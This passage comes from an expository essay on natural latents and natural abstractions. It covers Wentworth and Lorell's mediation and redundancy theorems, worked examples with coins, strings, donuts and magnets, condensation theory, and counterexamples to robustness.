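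Alice learns only that a translation exists. She still has to find it, and it may be complicated. The translation also goes only one way, because Bob's latent may include a great deal that hers leaves out. If Bob's latent is also natural, each can translate the other's. The theorem allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same two chunks and make exactly the same predictions about them.

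Wentworth and Lorell have several kinds of agent in mind, including people from different cultures, humans and AI systems, and scientists before and after a change of theory. A scientist who uses natural latents can expect them to carry over into a later theory if the old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly and the new one fully explains what those parts have in common. For example, scientists kept using the concept of temperature after they abandoned the theory that heat is a fluid.

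They also argue informally, without a theorem, that many different minds should be expected to end up using natural latents. A mind with limited memory or bandwidth benefits from the smallest mediator, while one that can't depend on any single input benefits from information that is redundant across all its inputs.

### The median of a thousand flips

Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example in which Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median result, which is heads if at least half the flips landed heads. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

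The two batches are the chunks. The bias is an exact mediator between them, so δ = 0. The candidate redund is the median of the first batch, which that batch determines exactly, so ε₁ = 0. The second batch usually determines it too, unless the coin is close to fair.

| Heads in the second batch | Chance that the first median is tails | Uncertainty about the first median |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 49% | 1.00 bits |
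| 510 | 32% | 0.90 bits |
| 520 | 18% | 0.68 bits |
| 540 | 3.5% | 0.22 bits |
| 560 | 0.3% | 0.03 bits |
| 600 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Because Carol considers every bias equally likely, every count of heads from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely. Most counts leave almost no doubt about the other median. Averaged over all counts, the uncertainty is 0.058 bits, so ε₂ = 0.058. The two medians disagree about 1.8% of the time.

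Wentworth and Lorell state their bound using the larger redundancy error twice:

H(median | bias) ≤ 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

Someone who knows the coin's bias therefore has at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first median. They leave it as an exercise to show that keeping the two redundancy errors separate lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. This example is simple enough that we can also calculate the uncertainty directly, and it is about 0.041 bits.

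The median is a good redund but a poor mediator. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, since each gives a fairly precise estimate of the bias. The first median accounts for just under 1 bit of this and leaves about 2.9 bits unexplained.

### Why the exact average fails

The exact average of the rolls fails both conditions when used as the latent in place of the bias. It is still an excellent estimate of the bias, which nobody can observe directly.

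Suppose a coin lands heads 537 times in 1,000 flips. If you know this total and have seen 536 heads in the first 999 flips, the last flip must be heads. The flips are therefore not independent given the exact total, so mediation fails. Weak redundancy fails too, because you can't know from the first 999 flips alone whether the total is 536 or 537. For a coin of unknown bias, leaving out the last flip leaves about 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the total on average.

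The alternative is to sample a bias at random from the range that is plausible given the flips. With 537 heads, the sampled bias might be 52.1% or 55.0%, and is typically about 1.6 percentage points from the average. A single flip changes the average by only 0.1 points, which is too small to detect amid this random scatter. The sampled bias has exactly the same statistical relationship to the flips as the true bias, so the flips are independent given the sampled bias. Leaving out one flip now loses about 0.0007 bits of information instead of 0.72.

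The exact average still fails as a mediator when the flips are divided into large batches. If you know the total number of heads in both batches, you can subtract the heads in the first to get the number in the second. The total is a worse mediator than no latent at all, because Carol's two batches share about 5.1 bits when you know the exact total and 3.9 bits when you know nothing about the coin.

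The sampled bias also has to be rounded under the 2025 condition, because its later digits are random and no batch can determine them. Coarse rounding makes the value easy to learn from either batch but leaves more of what the batches share unexplained. The discussion under *$500 Bounty Problem* gives the example of the bias's first bit, which roughly records whether the coin favours heads. This bit is redundant but does not mediate. For Carol's batches, its redundancy error is about 0.04 bits and its mediation error is 2.9 bits. If you instead record which tenth of the range from 0 to 1 the bias falls in, the redundancy error is about 0.3 bits and the mediation error is about 1 bit.

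### Chunks without distance

Both conditions depend only on the joint distribution of the chunks and the latent, not on distance. The theorem holds for two cards lying side by side as well as for two chunks of gas at opposite ends of a box. Wentworth and Lorell say that they usually picture the chunks as separate in space or time, but that the mathematics doesn't require it.

Distance matters in the gas example because it helps satisfy mediation. Neighbouring chunks of gas, like neighbouring patches of a gear, stay correlated even when you know the latent, and choosing chunks farther apart removes most of that correlation. In another of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, the chunks are the states of one system at two times, far enough apart that everything except some conserved quantity has been scrambled. That quantity is then a natural latent between the two states. The two cards satisfy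 mediation because they are drawn independently from separate packs.

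## Is information that travels far the same as information that is redundant?

Wentworth thought so in 2022, but his argument relied on the locality theorem, whose proof failed. The later theorem, that a mediator determines every redund, proves half of the equivalence without infinite limits. The other half is false in general, and simple examples show how.

### From redundant to transmitted

Take one patch of metal near the axle of a gear and another near the rim. Let Λ be the rotation speed, rounded coarsely enough that either patch determines it with at most ε bits of uncertainty. Any ring of metal between the patches is a Markov blanket, so the patches are independent given the state M of that ring. M is therefore a mediator with no error. The theorem of Wentworth and Lorell covers every mediator, and applying it to a blanket takes one line:

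H(Λ|M) ≤ 0 + ε + ε = 2ε

If each patch leaves 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the speed, every ring between them leaves at most 0.02 bits. By a standard inequality, the chance that a best guess is wrong is at most half the remaining uncertainty in bits. A guess based on any one ring is therefore wrong at most 1% of the time. Guesses based on two different rings disagree at most 2% of the time, so the equation g(M) = g′(M′) holds between any two rings with probability at least 98%. The telephone theorem gives such equations only in the limit of infinite distance. Here the bound doesn't depend on the number of rings, as long as the patch on the far side still determines the speed.

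Redundant information also counts as abstract under the 2020 definition. Suppose two distant chunks each determine Λ exactly. If two states of the first chunk imply different values of Λ, they must also give different forecasts of the second chunk. The 2020 summary distinguishes any two states that give different forecasts, so it must include Λ.

With errors, we can apply the theorem to the most useless latent available, the constant 7. As a mediator between X₁ and X₂, its error is everything they share, so

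H(Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂) + 2ε

If a redund has 5 bits of entropy, the chunks must share at least 5 − 2ε bits.

All of this requires that both distant chunks determine Λ. Weak redundancy isn't enough, because a number is weakly redundant even if only two neighbouring chunks contain it, and a ring farther out may contain no information about that number.

### From transmitted to redundant

The telephone theorem's constraint can be determined nearly exactly from any sufficiently late layer, so it is redundant across late layers, but not necessarily between a late layer and the source.

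For example, suppose the first clerk copies the coin's result with a 10% chance of error and every later clerk copies perfectly. All the slips then agree, and each has 0.53 bits of information about the coin, however long the line is. They all record the first clerk's reading, and knowing the coin's result still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about that reading. Either reading can occur with either result, so the only variables that both the coin and the last slip determine exactly are constants. Information theorists call the entropy of the largest exact redund the *Gács–Körner common information*. They have known since the 1970s that it can be zero for two variables that share a lot of information.

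A layer may also transmit information that no single part of it reveals. Suppose someone wants to send a yes-or-no message. They flip a coin, write the result on one slip, and write on a second slip either the same result (for "yes") or its opposite (for "no"). Clerks then copy both slips perfectly down the line. Each pair of slips determines the message, but neither slip alone has any information about it. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely, the two slips are independent, so they have no redundant information.

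### Cutting the string tree in two

Those examples depend on contrived details, a careless first clerk and a secret code. The tree of strings, in which a person cuts two new pieces to match each old one, fails in the same way without them. Wentworth looked at whole rounds of copying, but we can instead separate the descendants of the first copy from those of the second and treat each half as a chunk.

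The first cut gives each half an error with variance σ², and later rounds add almost as much again. After n rounds, the average length in one half measures the original with a variance of

σ² + σ²(1 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹)

which approaches 2σ². The errors of the two halves are independent, so averaging the halves brings the variance back down towards σ², as before. The table again assumes that original lengths follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10σ.

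| Round | Typical change in the overall average since the previous round | Typical gap between the averages of the two halves | Information the halves share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71σ | 1.41σ | 2.83 bits |
| 2 | 0.50σ | 1.73σ | 2.55 bits |
| 5 | 0.18σ | 1.97σ | 2.37 bits |
| 10 | 0.03σ | 2.00σ | 2.34 bits |

The last column is calculated from the correlation between the halves' averages, which approaches 100/102. For normal variables with correlation ρ, the shared information is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), which is about 2.34 bits at that limit.

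So the average of the whole collection stabilizes, but the averages of the two halves stay about 2σ apart. Unlike estimates from two batches of die rolls, they don't converge with more data, because later copying can't correct the error in the first cut.

Given the original length, the halves are exactly independent, but neither half can determine that length. Even by the older standard of strong redundancy, it falls short, because one half provides about 0.49 bits less information about it than both halves together. A very coarse latent, which records only whether the first half's average is longer or shorter than the average original, does better on redundancy. The second half gives the opposite answer about 6% of the time and leaves 0.20 bits of uncertainty about the latent. But this latent leaves about 1.5 of the 2.34 bits shared by the halves unexplained.

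If we instead use two widely separated rounds as the chunks, the average, suitably rounded, is an excellent redund but a terrible mediator. Each string in round ten has its own descendants in every later round, and the average length of those descendants gives the string's own length to within about σ. Round ten therefore shares about 8 bits with a much later round through the overall average, and roughly 1,000 more through the differences among its 1,024 strings. This is consistent with the telephone theorem, which describes what late rounds reveal about the original string, all of which the average contains, rather than everything that two late rounds have in common.

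### Why impossible combinations matter

The two halves of the string tree have no exact natural latent, because any length in one half can occur with any length in the other. The two coin flips had no exact latent for the same reason. The argument below is for variables with a finite number of values.

1. If Λ is an exact redund of X₁ and X₂, then Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1.
2. Fix one value x₂. If every x₁ can occur with it, then f₁(x₁) = f₂(x₂) for every x₁.
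3. So f₁ has the same value everywhere, and Λ is a constant.
4. A constant can be a mediator only if the chunks were independent to begin with.

For lengths, the same argument works with probability densities, apart from exceptions that have probability zero. Adding more chunks doesn't change the conclusion, because if every combination of values is possible, so is every combination for any two chunks. Allowing noise in the latent doesn't change it either, because under strong redundancy the forecasts P[Λ|X₁] and P[Λ|X₂] must match for every possible pair of values, so steps 2 and 3 apply to the forecasts instead.

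This agrees with the deterministic constraint that Wentworth and Lorell require in the exact case, because a nontrivial constraint must rule something out.

One reader asked why zeros should matter so much when the theory tolerates small errors everywhere else. Wentworth answered that small errors turn the zeros into near-zeros. If one chunk of gas indicates 10°C, the chance that another indicates 20°C must be tiny. By the inequality used for the gear, if each of two chunks leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Λ, the best guesses of Λ from the two chunks disagree with probability at most ε. The string halves disagree too often for a good redund to contain much information.

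### Three boxes of donuts

Shared information can fail to be redundant because of noise, or because only some of the chunks share it. A reader, Rimon, imagined taking one donut from each of three boxes. The ratio of big to small donuts is the same in every box. Boxes 1 and 2 also have the same ratio of vanilla to chocolate, but box 3 has a different one. Rimon asked whether the correlation between the first two donuts means there is no natural latent, and if so, why anyone would want a definition that leaves out the common size ratio.

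As with the genomes, the donuts share information only if the ratios are unknown. In an extreme version that gives exact numbers, all the donuts in a box are identical. One fair coin flip sets the size for all three boxes, a second sets the flavour for boxes 1 and 2, and a third sets the flavour for box 3.

| Latent | What the donuts still share, given the latent | Most uncertainty left by any single donut | Most uncertainty left after leaving out one donut |
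|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Size and the flavour of boxes 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Size and both flavours | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The answer to Rimon depends on which kind of redundancy we require. Under weak redundancy, the second row has an exact natural latent, because if either box 1 or box 2 is removed, the flavour can still be determined from the other. Under the 2025 condition, the row has no exact natural latent. Donuts 1 and 3 have only their size in common, so every redund is a function of size, and size doesn't explain why donuts 1 and 2 always have the same flavour.

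Another reader raised a more realistic version of the problem. People in some groups, such as children, have more in common with each other than with everyone else. A latent that makes all individuals independent must therefore include facts about every such group, and weak redundancy allows this because no fact depends on any one person. The reader thought this was too much to include in the concept "human". The second row of the table has the same defect, because its summary of all three boxes includes a flavour that box 3 lacks.

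A reader replied to Rimon by splitting each donut into its size and its flavour. The three sizes have a natural latent, while the three flavours don't and become part of the rest of the world. But the reader noticed that one could probably split almost any set of objects so that some part of each fits a natural latent. A good method should find the concept "tree" in a thousand trees but nothing in a mixture of car tyres, trees, hydrogen atoms, wallpapers and philosophy papers. The reader first suggested checking how much of the original information the split keeps, then suspected that the obvious procedure would just collect everything the objects share. Rimon accepted that the donuts were badly divided into chunks, since any method for finding abstractions has to choose good chunks anyway, but asked why a suitable split should always exist.

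### Giving each piece of information its own scope

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* (2025) deals with partial sharing by allowing a separate latent for every subset of the chunks, rather than requiring one latent to serve them all. In *Condensation* (2025), Abram Demski compares the latents to notebooks at an information desk, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions, the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that the clerk never fetches more text than the answers require.

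In the mathematical version, the questions are about chunks, and the latents tagged with a chunk must be enough to reconstruct it. The score for a set of questions is the total entropy of the latents fetched, where each latent's entropy is conditional on the latents with larger sets of tags. This score can't be less than the entropy of the chunks those questions are about. If the two are equal for every set of questions, the condensation is perfect.

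The donuts have a perfect condensation, with size stored under {1,2,3}, the shared flavour under {1,2}, and the other flavour under {3}. Answering a question about box 1, or about boxes 1 and 2, then takes 2 bits, and answering one about boxes 1 and 3 takes 3 bits, which is the minimum possible in each case.

Filing the shared flavour anywhere else wastes a bit. If it is filed under {1,2,3}, answering a question about box 3 takes 3 bits instead of 2. If separate copies are filed under {1} and {2}, answering a question about both boxes takes 3 bits instead of 2. These are the same failures of redundancy and mediation shown in the first two rows of the table. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) proves that the extra bits always split into two such parts, one for latents that the chunks in question don't determine and one for dependence between latents that the hierarchy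 of tags doesn't explain.

Kirchner's *Elementary condensation* (2026) gives a similar example in which three words share a topic, either animals or tools. If someone files the topic under {2,3} instead of {1,2,3}, they have to store the first word in full, topic included. Anyone answering a question about the first two words then has to read 4 bits instead of 3, because they read the topic twice.

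*A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (2026), by Gillen and Chiang, connects the two theories with several theorems. Given a condensation with a small error, collecting every latent that contributes to more than one chunk produces an approximate natural latent in the weak sense. For the donuts, this gives size and the shared flavour, the second row of the table. The latent filed under all the chunks is natural in the strong sense if it contains almost everything the chunks share. That condition fails here because of the shared flavour. Conversely, any strong natural latent gives a condensation with twice the error, in which the latent is filed under all the chunks and each chunk is filed under itself.

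Condensation also has its own version of translation between agents. If Alice and Bob both have perfect condensations of the same chunks, then each of Alice's latents is a function of all of Bob's latents that have at least the same tags. Gillen and Chiang show that the corresponding result for two natural latents is a special case.

Partial sharing is therefore manageable, but noise is still a problem. In a perfect condensation, each chunk with a given tag must by itself determine the latent exactly, which is the 2025 redundancy condition applied to a subset of the chunks. By the argument about impossible combinations, only a constant can go under both halves of the string tree, so the two halves have no perfect condensation.

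Demski points out that some systems don't have even an approximately perfect condensation. A simple example is the two fair coins and the light that is on when they differ. Any two of the three are independent, so no exact redund can be filed under two or more of them. If each is filed separately, a question about all three requires 3 bits, although 2 would be enough because any two determine the third.

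Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* (2026) relaxes the redundancy requirement to allow for both noise and partial sharing. In an *almost perfect condensation*, an observer must be able to recover a latent, to within a small error, from any sufficiently large number of the chunks that it contributes to. In Eisenstat's example, there are many dice of unknown bias, and each observation is the total from rolling two of them once. No single observation determines a die's bias, and any given die has no effect on most observations. But the biases are suitable latents if each die contributes to enough observations and no two dice contribute to nearly the same ones.

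If the sets of tags within each of two such condensations also differ clearly from one another, the latents of the two condensations match one to one. Without this extra condition, a small set of latents in one condensation still determines each latent in the other. Eisenstat considers the condition too strict for systems that have structure at every scale, such as the string tree. *Research directions in condensation* uses a random walk as a test case, in which a walker steps left or right at random each second. Given the walker's position at any moment, the past and future are independent, so one can file the position at a middle moment under the whole walk, then a middle position under each part, and so on for smaller parts. But someone who cuts the walk ten seconds later gets a different latent, typically about three steps away. Eisenstat expects each latent in one scheme to be nearly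 a function of a few latents in the other, and leaves open whether a closer match is possible.

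## Does a definition of abstraction need a notion of distance?

The 2020 definition requires specifying which parts of a system are far apart. The telephone theorem also requires a source and an endless series of blankets around it. Natural latents need only a list of chunks and their joint distribution. The newer definition therefore applies more widely, but it loses several things that distance provided.

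### The case for dropping it

The telephone theorem gives a separate summary for each series of blankets. But a natural latent between two fixed patches of a gear is the same for every series, because each blanket is a mediator between the patches and every mediator determines the latent.

Kinds of things also fit the newer definition better. A pencil in Lima and one in Oslo both show that pencils have graphite cores, regardless of the distance between them. The genomes of two strangers resemble each other because of shared ancestors. Treating each generation as a blanket would require a family tree going back thousands of generations, while checking for redundancy requires only a model of the genomes.

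Even laws may qualify as natural abstractions. Police officers and courts across a country enforce mostly the same laws, so an observer can learn them from many groups of people. Wentworth argued only that laws are redundant in this sense. He set mediation aside because these people would be independent only after conditioning on many lower-level facts as well as the laws.

A reader of *The Plan 2025 Update* thought natural latents grouped too many different things together. A particular rigid object seemed to the reader importantly different from a kind of thing, such as "tree", and the reader later found that this distinction is elementary in the formal study of meaning. The theory can express the difference, but only through the choice of chunks over which a latent is natural. A wooden chair's position and orientation are natural over its parts at one moment, its shape is natural over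 the same chair at different times, and general facts about chairs are natural over large batches of chairs.

With kinds, this makes the definition look circular, since anyone collecting batches of dogs must already know which animals are dogs. Wentworth compares the problem to clustering. A clustering program starts with a guess at the groups, works out the typical features of each, moves every animal to the group it fits best, and repeats. The two steps impose different equations, so usually only a few groupings satisfy both. A reader objected that someone still has to know which features are relevant. Wentworth agreed that this was a separate choice, but he expected most broad selections to give the same groups, because dogs differ from other animals in their genomes, faces, fur and barks. The gear needs no such procedure, because a patch is a set of atoms that are close together.

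### What distance explained

*The Telephone Theorem* starts from the fact that physical laws are local. Anything that affects a distant object must pass through many layers, and any layer can add noise. In the game of telephone, players usually garble the words but may still pass on the length of the message fairly reliably. So if noise is common, we should expect most detail to disappear with distance. Wentworth thought this also explained why people tend to picture information as something one either has or lacks, since that is roughly true of the information that reaches them from far away.

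Mediation and redundancy describe what information is left but don't explain why the rest disappeared. The 2025 paper explains this in its examples. Wentworth and Lorell expect chaos to make chunks of gas nearly independent given the temperature, but only if the chunks are not too close together. When the chunks are the states of one system at two times, enough time has to pass between them for chaos to scramble everything that isn't conserved.

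For example, suppose two people each keep half of a 52-card deck in their own box and shuffle it repeatedly. After each shuffle, there is a one in a thousand chance that they swap a random card. Describing the arrangement takes about 226 bits, of which 49 record which cards are in which box and 177 record the order within each box. The chunks are the arrangement now and the arrangement some time later.

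- After two shuffles, much of the order remains, so the division of cards between the boxes doesn't explain everything the two arrangements share.
- After 20 shuffles, the original order is gone. The later arrangement leaves only about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the original division, which is therefore a good natural latent.
- After 100,000 shuffles, about 100 swaps have scrambled the division as well, and only a constant is left.

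This explains why the order disappears and the division lasts, much as the telephone theorem would. But the explanation depends on the dynamics and on the time between the two chunks, which is a distance. Later work has therefore recovered this part of the old theory in examples but has not proved a general theorem.

### When no natural latent exists

The telephone theorem applies to every chain, although the surviving constraint is trivial if all the information is lost. The 2020 summary also always exists, since one can use the whole forecast of the distant variables as the summary. However, a natural latent may not exist, even approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell note that the interesting natural latents are usually approximate.

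Distance can make a good natural latent possible. The coin and the first careless clerk's slip share 0.53 bits. A constant explains none of this. The coin's result explains all of it, but someone who sees only the slip still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the result, so neither is a good natural latent. The coin and the tenth slip share only 0.008 bits, so a constant is now an excellent natural latent, though an uninformative one. The clerks in between have removed almost all the partial information that the first slip carried about the coin. Distance doesn't always remove partial information, as the two halves of the string tree show.

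The same thing happens in a more realistic setting, the *Ising model*, which is physicists' standard model of magnets. Tiny magnets on a grid each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. There is no natural latent if the chunks are single magnets, because each one interacts with its neighbours, so the chunks have to be large blocks that are far apart. When the tendency to align is weak, distant blocks are nearly independent, so a constant is a natural latent. When it is strong, most of the grid points the same way, and that shared direction is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell think of a phase change as a change to the set of variables that are natural latents.

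Exactly at the changeover, neither the direction nor a constant works well. The correlation between two magnets falls by only about 16% each time the distance between them doubles, so two blocks must be thousands of times their own width apart before the correlation between their averages drops to 0.1. At ordinary separations, one block doesn't reliably predict the other's direction, but a constant doesn't explain the correlation between them.

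Condensation recovers some of what is lost when no single latent fits, but perfect condensations don't always exist either. There is still no general theorem about which physical systems have many informative natural latents, and one reviewer of the theory listed this as an open question.

### Scale and intervention

Distance also set a scale, since a gear's speed matters across a room but not in another galaxy. The size and position of the chunks can now set that scale instead. One cat's genome is a natural latent over that cat's cells, while the features cats share are a natural latent over cats worldwide.

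One reader worried that the world contains far too many latents for an agent to track, most of them about things as obscure as rare microbes. Wentworth suggested that latents spread over more space and time are more likely to matter, unless the agent has reason to expect to deal repeatedly with something specific, such as one particular cat. The reader doubted that spread was the right measure, because what cats have in common matters to a mouse, which has to avoid every cat it meets, but may matter less to most other agents than cats' total effect on the ecosystem. Wentworth's suggestion is a rule of thumb for choosing among latents, and the definition doesn't include it.

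Chunks can also be too small. No one can tell from a single atom that it belongs to a dog, since the same atom could be in a cat or an elephant. Wentworth agreed that everyday abstractions fall between the two kinds of redundancy. Requiring that "dog" be learnable from every atom separately is too strict, but people can still recognise a dog with far more than one atom missing.

The causal variant of the 2020 definition has no counterpart in the 2023 or 2025 conditions, because those conditions concern a joint distribution, which doesn't determine what happens when someone intervenes. Suppose a rod connects two dials, so that they always show the same number. Two other dials always agree because both follow a radio signal. The two pairs can have the same joint distribution, and the shared number is then an exact natural latent for both. But if you turn one dial by hand, the other moves only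 if a rod connects them.

### Two descriptions of two particles

The choice of chunks now serves much of the purpose that distance used to serve. This choice already played some part in the older definition. Wentworth's slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, which still define abstraction by distance, present it as an empirical fact that "we can pick the chunks so that the summaries are low-dimensional". But in the newer definition, the chunks are the only thing to choose.

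Chan, Lang and Jenner showed how much can depend on it. In their example, two particles on a line are either both on the positive side or both on the negative side. To make the example exact, suppose that a fair coin flip puts both particles near +10 cm or both near −10 cm, and that each particle also gets its own normally distributed offset, typically about 1 cm. If the chunks are the two positions, either position reveals the side, and the positions are independent once you know the side. The side is therefore a natural latent with 1 bit of information.

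One can also describe the same particles by their centre of mass and the separation vector between them. The centre of mass still reveals the side. The separation depends only on the offsets and is independent of the centre of mass here, so the only natural latent of these two new chunks is a constant. Physicists use both descriptions, and each contains all the information in the other.

A similar trick works for any two continuous variables. With two particles, we can keep the first position and replace the second with its percentile in its distribution given the first. These two numbers determine both positions, yet they are always independent. So if every reversible change of description is allowed, a joint distribution can't single out an abstraction, and something else has to specify which variables belong together.

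Wentworth answered that locality in space and time determines how to divide the world into variables. He argued that it makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of five patches of the world that are far apart, and that an agent's senses don't normally mix them this way. How someone describes each patch separately doesn't matter. For example, measuring one particle's position in inches doesn't change what the position reveals about the latent or what information it shares with the other particle. Another commenter added that an agent's sensors and limbs are in particular places, so the agent has to divide the world locally to some extent, though it can still do so more or less finely.

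One of the three critics was tentatively sceptical, and considered the centre of mass a perfectly reasonable variable even though it mixes particles that may be far apart. The critic also pointed out that many local changes can add up to a change that isn't local. In a row of 1,000 chunks, for example, one could swap the contents of chunks 1 and 2, then of 2 and 3, and so on. Each swap involves only neighbours, but after 999 swaps the original content of chunk 1 is in chunk 1,000. Limiting how far such changes may spread would rule this out, but would again require a notion of distance.

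Wentworth's answer is plausible for the form in which information first reaches an observer, and it rules out the percentile trick, but it doesn't determine which regions to use. Suppose two cylinders of gas push against opposite sides of a movable wall that conducts no heat. At equilibrium their pressures are equal, but their temperatures may differ. Two chunks from the left cylinder share both pressure and temperature, while one chunk from each cylinder shares only the pressure. Both choices are local, but they give different latents.

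Wentworth and Lorell assume that agents can agree on some division, and suggest that agents who want to communicate should look for parts of the world over which natural latents exist. Their central theorem also gives a way to compare different divisions. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a natural latent over their own chunks. If each of Bob's chunks also determines Alice's latent, then Bob's latent determines hers, because it mediates between his chunks. If the reverse also holds, the two latents are equivalent. Alice and Bob pass this test with any sizeable chunks of a single box of gas, but they fail it in the two cylinders, because a chunk on the right doesn't reveal the temperature on the left.

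### Redundant records in physics

A physicist who read the exchange recognised the problem from quantum mechanics. In *quantum Darwinism*, a theory developed by Wojciech Zurek and others, a fact about an object becomes classical when many separate parts of the surroundings each hold a record of it. For example, many of the photons that bounce off a chair carry information about its position, so people who see different photons agree on where it is. The physicist's work uses this redundancy to identify the *branches* of a quantum state, each of which behaves like an ordinary classical world.

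The parallel is close. Redundancy explains why observers with different evidence agree, and some work in this field uses a quantum version of Markov blankets. Stricter versions of the theory also require the records to be independent of each other once the recorded fact is known, which is the mediation condition.

These physicists face the same difficulty over variables. Like Wentworth, several of them resolve it by dividing the world into regions of space. The branches should stay the same under any operation on a single region, but not under operations that mix regions. This supports locality as a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't show that distance is unnecessary, since the physicists explicitly rely on it.

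The same reader suggested that conserved quantities such as energy are also useful because their present values can be used to predict their future values. Someone who knows how temperature and pressure vary through a fluid can work out, without tracking molecules, how they will change. Neither mediation nor redundancy requires an abstraction to be predictable in this way. One of the three critics thought Wentworth was deliberately pursuing something different, but was unsure of having understood him correctly.

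### Does the observer choose the abstraction?

A 2026 essay argues that even Wentworth's favourite example, the gas, depends on choices that physics doesn't determine. To define the entropy of a gas, physicists divide its possible states into small cells and count them, so the result depends on the size of the cells. Halving the width of the cells along every axis of position and velocity adds six bits per molecule.

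This is true of entropy, but the energy, volume and number of molecules don't change with the size of the cells. Finding a natural latent also doesn't involve choosing cells, and once the chunks are fixed, all exact natural latents over them are equivalent. The essay's other objection is that temperature corresponds to no single microscopic property, since a gas of molecules and a gas of photons can both have a temperature. The definition allows for this because redundancy requires only that the results agree, and an observer can compute the same temperature from two gases in thermal contact by using a different method for each.

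The essay is more persuasive about grouping. Physicists who study how a system looks at larger scales must first decide how to combine its small parts into blocks, and different choices can lead to different large-scale descriptions. Deciding how to divide a system into chunks is the same problem. The essay accepts the mathematics of natural latents but disputes the further claim that the important variables in the real world will generally satisfy the conditions for them.

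Locality alone doesn't determine a unique natural latent. For example, four offices might stand at the corners of a square, with each pair of neighbours sharing a random password that the other two offices don't know. If the chunks are the left and right halves of the square, the natural latent consists of the passwords shared along the top and bottom edges; if they are the top and bottom halves, it consists of those shared along the left and right edges. Both divisions are local and both latents are exact, but the latents have no information in common. Treating each office as a separate chunk avoids the choice between halves, but then no natural latent exists.

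A box of gas avoids this dilemma because any information two distant chunks share can also be found in every other sizeable chunk. A proof that this holds approximately, at finite distances, for a broad class of systems with local laws and enough noise would do much to settle the question. It would provide a finite replacement for the 2022 claim that distant chunks are independent given whatever resampling conserves. Distance would then be needed only to pick out large, separate regions, and the choice of regions wouldn't matter. If ordinary materials behaved more like the four offices, a natural latent would depend on how the world was divided, and someone would still have to say which parts to compare, as in 2020.

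## What the finite error bounds guarantee, and where they fail

The theorem that a mediator determines every redund is finite in that it applies to a fixed number of chunks, bounds the errors in bits and involves no limit.

Wentworth got only weak results when he added error terms to the telephone theorem, because small errors accumulate over many steps. Suppose a line of clerks passes along the result of a coin flip, each copying the previous slip with an error rate of one in a thousand. Any slip leaves only 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the next, so neighbouring slips nearly satisfy a deterministic constraint. But the thousandth slip has just 0.013 bits of information about the coin flip. The newer theorem relates two chunks directly, so its error doesn't grow with the number of layers between them.

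### Many chunks

The error can still grow with the number of chunks. Under the 2023 conditions, the aim is to show that one latent adds little information about the chunks once another is known. *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* bounds this added information chunk by chunk and sums over all n chunks, each of which contributes its own share of the mediation and redundancy errors.

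This growth is sometimes real. Suppose 1,000 slips record independent coin flips, and one more slip records whether the number of heads is odd or even. A constant mediates between the 1,001 slips with an error of only 1 bit, because treating them as independent misses only the parity. Anyone who loses a slip can work it out from the others, so the complete record is weakly redundant with no error. The total error across the two tests is therefore 1 bit, yet the constant and the complete record differ by 1,000 bits.

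Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many chunks into two large ones. This works for the slips, because if someone sorts them into two piles, neither pile reveals the complete record, so the record is no longer redundant. They also expect much better bounds from grouping the rolls of a die, but for a coin of unknown bias the gain doesn't appear in this calculation. The redundancy errors add up to about 0.7 bits with 1,000 separate flips, and to about 1 bit with two batches of 500, where each error is about half a bit. Both totals bound how much a sampled bias reveals about the flips to someone who knows the true bias, which is about 0.5 bits. Splitting the data finely does no harm here because the error per flip shrinks as fast as the number of flips grows.

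Strong redundancy removes the dependence on n, because we can pick any two chunks and ignore the rest. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes it as "way more than we need", since matching two agents' latents requires it over only two or three chunks. But strong redundancy excludes latents like the bias of a die when each chunk is a single roll.

### Two agents who almost agree

All these bounds assume that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about the chunks. Wentworth and Lorell hoped to show that nearly identical predictions, with a small KL divergence between the two distributions, would guarantee similar natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample.

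The chunks are the input and output of a channel that carries a million random bits. The output equals the input if the channel works, and is a million unrelated random bits if it is broken. Alice assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in 10¹⁵, to the channel being broken, and Bob assigns the same probability to it working.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Natural latent | The input | A constant |
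| Mediation error | 0 | About 10⁻⁹ bits |
| Largest redundancy error | About 10⁻⁹ bits | 0 |
| Information in the latent | 1,000,000 bits | 0 |

The two agents' distributions diverge by about 50 bits in either direction, because that much evidence would move either agent to the other's view. Their latents are almost perfectly natural but differ by a million bits.

Larger channels make the mismatch worse. For a channel of N bits and a probability of 2⁻ᵐ, the divergence is about m bits, the errors are about N/2ᵐ, and the latents differ by N bits. If N = 2^(m/2), the errors shrink towards zero as m grows, while the difference between the latents grows exponentially with the divergence.

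Alice and Bob arguably don't agree at all. Each expects the opposite of what the other expects, and 50 bits is small only compared with a million. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledged that the two distributions are intuitively very different, but they were reluctant to give up the KL divergence because they wanted to connect the theory to thermodynamics, which requires bounds on information over the whole system.

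The problem remains when the disagreement is slight. Suppose Dana gives the channel a one-in-a-thousand chance of working. The divergence between Dana's distribution and Bob's is 0.001 bits in one direction and 0.04 in the other. Dana can use the latent "the message if it got through, otherwise 'failed'", which is natural to within about 0.011 bits. It holds 1,000 bits of information on average, because it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of holding a million bits, while Bob's constant holds none. No measure of closeness that tolerates a one-in-a-thousand disagreement can rule out such a difference.

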